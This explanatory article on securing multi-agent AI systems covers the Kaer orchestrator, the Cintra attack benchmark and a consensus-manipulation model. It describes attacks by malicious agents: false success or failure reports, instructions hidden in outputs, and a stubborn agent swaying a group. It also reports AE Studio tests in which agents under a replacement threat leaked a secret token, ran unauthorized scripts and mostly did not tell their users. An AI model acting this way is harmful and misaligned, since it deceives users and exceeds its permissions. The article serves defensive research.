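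The orchestrator first checks the *repair budget*, the fixed number of failures for which it will request a repair. It then sends the planner the reason for the failure, the user's request, the policies, the state of the plan and a record of earlier repairs, but nothing that an agent has written. The coding agent may leave notes on its progress, but only the same agent can read them, if it retries the subtask.

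When an input is missing, the first suggested repair is to connect the failed subtask to one that already produces that input. No existing subtask produces it, so the planner follows the next suggestion and inserts a subtask in which the web agent looks for the table. This becomes subtask 2, the coding agent's work becomes subtask 3, and the planner connects the output of subtask 2 to subtask 3.

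The orchestrator applies these changes to a copy of the plan and checks the four conditions. If the planner had forgotten to rewire subtask 3, the copy would fail, because nothing would use the table. If the task policy doesn't include web browsing, the orchestrator asks the user for permission. If the user refuses, the orchestrator blocks the repair, and the planner cannot propose it again for the same failure. If the copy passes, it replaces the old plan and the web agent starts work. No operator can change the file agent's completed subtask.

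A malicious coding agent could make the same report when it already had the table. This would cause a needless web search, but the coding agent could not choose the website, because the planner writes the web agent's instructions. The coding agent could also keep reporting failures until the budget ran out and the task ended without a result, unless the planner reassigned its work first. But no report can loosen the policy, whereas the robot controllers that repaired a violated assumption rewrote that assumption to allow whatever they had just observed.

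### The Cintra benchmark

Mallick and colleagues found no benchmark that combined attacks with tasks that require replanning, so they built one called *Cintra*. Its 14 tasks run in a simulated environment, and each contains an obstacle that the user's request does not mention. Five tasks involve an unreliable agent or tool, such as an online shop that limits how many requests one client can make. Another five need steps that become clear only along the way, for example when each error in a program hides the next. In the other four, the planner doesn't know where the data is or what form it takes.

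Cintra also has 14 attacker objectives. Eight concern integrity, such as replacing the user's request or ending the task early. Two concern confidentiality, such as sending files to an outside address, and four concern availability, such as locking a database. Mallick and colleagues paired each objective with every task that had the necessary agents and resources, which gave 164 combinations. They ran each combination five times, for 820 attack trials per system and language model. They also ran each task five times with honest agents, for 70 benign trials.

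The table gives the share of attacks that each system blocked, followed by the share of benign trials that it completed.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% / 74.3% | 76.3% / 60.0% | 72.3% / 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
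| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |

On GPT-5.6 Sol, 63 attacks succeeded against Kaer, 248 against ControlValve and 533 against Magentic-One. Kaer also completed more benign trials than ControlValve, 45 to 38, but this advantage is less certain because it is small and the trials cover only 14 tasks. The gap is much wider with GPT-5.6 Terra, at 46 to 24.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kaer blocked barely more attacks than ControlValve and completed nine fewer benign trials. In about a third of Kaer's failed trials with this model, every agent had reported success although the final result was wrong. Kaer revises a plan only when it is notified of a failure, so it never tried to repair the plans in these trials.

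The second row of the table shows the effect of the fixed failure reports, because that version of Kaer differs only in that the planner reads an explanation in the failed agent's own words. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 199 attacks succeeded against this free-text version. The fixed reports reduced that number by about two thirds, but Kaer completed seven fewer trials out of 70. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the fixed reports halved the number of successful attacks, and Kaer completed four more trials than the free-text version.

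Most of the lost tasks depended on something an agent learned during the work. An agent in Kaer can report that it could not find a revenue figure, but it cannot add that a document it read mentions the company's investor page. Kaer solved the same eight tasks with both GPT models and rarely completed the other six. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Magentic-One, which reads full replies, completed every trial with unknown data, while Kaer completed 55%.

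The overall security scores depend on the mix of attacks, and Kaer's designers chose attacks that target replanning. On GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks that removed a needed agent from the plan succeeded in 80% of trials against ControlValve and never against Kaer. But attacks that locked a database succeeded in 20% of trials against Kaer and 5% against ControlValve, which was also slightly better at stopping planted scripts. Kaer's lead would be smaller on a benchmark with more of the attacks that ControlValve stops better.

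The malicious agent was always the file agent. Every task uses it, which makes the comparison between systems fair, but the results don't show how much damage a malicious agent with broader powers, such as running code, could do.

### Attacks that still succeed

On both GPT models, the most effective attack against Kaer was a false claim of success. The file agent skips its work and returns a message such as "Done". Kaer's orchestrator does not examine the output, so the next agent works with missing data and the user gets a wrong answer. This attack succeeded in 34% of trials on GPT-5.6 Sol. It never succeeded against Magentic-One on that model, because Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply and can notice when the work is missing. However, reading replies also exposes the orchestrator to any instructions they contain.

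An adversary can also hide instructions in completed work. The orchestrator passes the output to whichever agent needs it next, and if that agent follows the instructions, it acts with its own legitimate permissions. The text never reaches the planner, which has no failure to repair. The attack's success depends heavily on how readily the receiving model follows the hidden instructions. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, script attacks of this kind worked in more than half of the trials.

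The fixed list limits what an agent can report, but it can still report a listed failure that never happened. If the file agent falsely claims to lack a capability, the planner may reassign its subtask to the agent the adversary wanted. The adversary achieved this in 23% of trials on GPT-5.6 Sol. Reassigning the subtask is also the right response to an honest report, and it takes the subtask away from the malicious agent, so the result is less alarming than the figure suggests.

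An adversary who knows the list could go further and collect other agents' work by repeatedly reporting missing inputs. Mallick and colleagues argue that Kaer limits this attack without preventing it. Each report uses some of the repair budget, the planner may reassign the subtask at any point, and the agent can receive only outputs the policies allow it to see. In the trials, attempts to collect the other agents' results succeeded 5% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

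To catch false claims of success, Mallick and colleagues added an output check. After each subtask, a language model compares the output with the instructions and either accepts it or rejects it with reasons from the fixed list. Against an attacker who always claimed success, the check raised the share of blocked attacks from 86.6% to 96.8% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% on GPT-5.6 Terra. (The 92.3% in the table comes from trials in which the attacker could also report failures, so it is not the baseline for this improvement.) With DeepSeek V4 Pro, successful attacks fell to about a sixth, and Kaer completed 38 benign trials instead of 29, the same number as ControlValve.

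The check has to read untrusted text, so an adversary can try to give it instructions too. If the adversary persuades it to accept bad work, Kaer is no worse off than without the check. If it is persuaded to reject the work for a particular reason, the planner receives a report that the agent could have made itself. Most of the attacks that remained were reassignments, which the check can itself cause by rejecting the malicious agent's output.

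### Permitted plans and true reports

Kaer's four conditions keep a plan within its owner's limits, which is one part of the plan's integrity. As long as the trusted components work, the orchestrator never accepts a plan that grants a forbidden capability without the user's authorisation or sends an output to a forbidden agent. This holds whatever the agents write, and even if the planner chooses badly. The 92.3% is weaker evidence, because it measures how often particular attacks failed against a particular model.

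The conditions do not ensure that the plan serves its owner's goal. Suppose the file agent in the hospital example changes the delivery times before it passes on the log, so that the emergency ward's average comes out at 9 minutes instead of 14. The user gets a false answer even though every agent has used only permitted tools and every output has gone to a permitted agent. The output check might not catch the change, because a complete and neatly formatted log looks like good work, whereas a reply of "Done" is easy to recognise as inadequate. Mallick and colleagues exclude the correctness of outputs because open-ended tasks usually have no known right answer to compare them with.

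An honest agent may also correctly report that it needs a capability outside the task policy, such as access to patient records, but a plan that acted on the report without the user's permission would exceed the owner's limits. Kaer handles this case well because it leaves the decision to the user. For the false log, the owner needs a second source of evidence, such as another agent that reads the original independently.

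### One stubborn agent in a group

A second opinion is less useful if the agents discuss the question and one of them lies persuasively. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) study this in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. Agents in an open network with no central authority exchange messages to try to agree on an answer. The attacker controls one or more agents and can only make them insist on a wrong answer and argue for it. It can't rewrite the other agents' instructions or change who talks to whom.

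Abedini and colleagues describe the discussion with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how people's opinions change in groups. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted average:

new belief = *γs* + (1 − *γ*)*αb* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) Σ *wⱼbⱼ*

Here *s* is the agent's original belief and *b* is its current one. The agent's *stubbornness*, *γ*, is its attachment to the original belief, and *α* is its resistance to changing its current one. The sum averages the neighbours' beliefs *bⱼ*, weighted by the agent's trust *wⱼ* in each neighbour. Abedini and colleagues report that this simple model closely matches the behaviour of groups of language models across several model families and tasks.

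For example, suppose five honest agents initially give a false answer 0% credence, while an adversary always gives it 100%. Each honest agent repeatedly updates its belief, putting 10% of the weight on its original belief, 45% on its current one and 45% on the average of the other five agents. If *b* is the honest agents' eventual belief in the false answer, then *b* = 0.45*b* + 0.45(0.2 + 0.8*b*), which gives *b* = 0.09/0.19, so one adversary among six raises the others' belief from zero to about 47%.

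| Change to the group | Honest agents' eventual belief in the false answer |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| They put no weight on their original beliefs | 100% |
| There are ten honest agents instead of five | 31% |
| They put 30% of the weight on their original beliefs | 19% |
| They cut the adversary's share of their trust from 20% to 2% | 8% |

The second row shows how a single adversary can take over. If no other agent holds on to its original belief, the adversary's belief is the only one that stays fixed, and adding honest agents only delays the takeover.

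The last three rows correspond to the three protections that Abedini and colleagues derive from the model. Adding agents requires more computing. Making agents more stubborn makes it harder for them to agree, even when one of them has learned something true that the others should accept. Reducing trust in the adversary avoids both problems, but the group has to work out whom to distrust. Abedini and colleagues propose a defence that adjusts the agents' trust in one another during the discussion. They report that it limits manipulation while preserving cooperation, even against attackers who adapt to it. Any system that bases trust on past behaviour still has to deal with an agent that behaves well until an important question comes up.

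Kaer avoids debate. Abedini and colleagues also consider networks in which all messages pass through a central agent, and the attacker may be that agent or one at the edge. Kaer has the same structure, but it assumes that the central agent is honest and removes persuasive content from failure reports. This suits a company that runs its own orchestrator better than an open network where no agent has the authority to act as one. Agents can still persuade each other through the free text in completed work.

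Robots that plan with language models may face the same problem when they exchange messages. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues), a survey of attacks and defences up to August 2026, lists trust among agents as one of the comparatively neglected topics.

### Pressure from a group of agents

Adversarial agents can also demand something in return for help. AE Studio, a company that ran an internal hackathon on the subject in 2026, asked coding agents to repair a faulty pricing service and told them to keep a token secret. The agents could visit a forum of 24 other agents that had the solution, but to join they had to hand over the token and run an installation script.

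The published figures come second-hand from TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, which quotes an interview in The Register. Agents gave away the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. When the researchers told agents that failure would lead to their replacement, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, refused every request in 50 trials.

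These numbers need caution because TechRadar also mentions 43 agents that gave away the token and 117 that ran the script, whereas 15% and 24% of 181 are only about 27 and 43. The larger counts probably include other runs. It is also unclear from the account whether the ordinary forum asked for the token and the script at all. If it did not, the comparison shows the effect of being asked as much as the effect of group pressure. Comparisons between models are incomplete because the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*.

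Nobody had made the coding agents malicious, yet only 8 of the 43 that gave away the token told their users without being asked. All 43 admitted it when asked. If this holds more widely, an orchestrator that waits for agents to report problems will miss many of them, even if the agents are honest. It could learn more by asking a direct question after each subtask, though this would not work with an agent that lies. An agent that never receives the token can't trade it for help. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, recommends assuming that outsiders can get at anything a model can access, and storing secrets accordingly.
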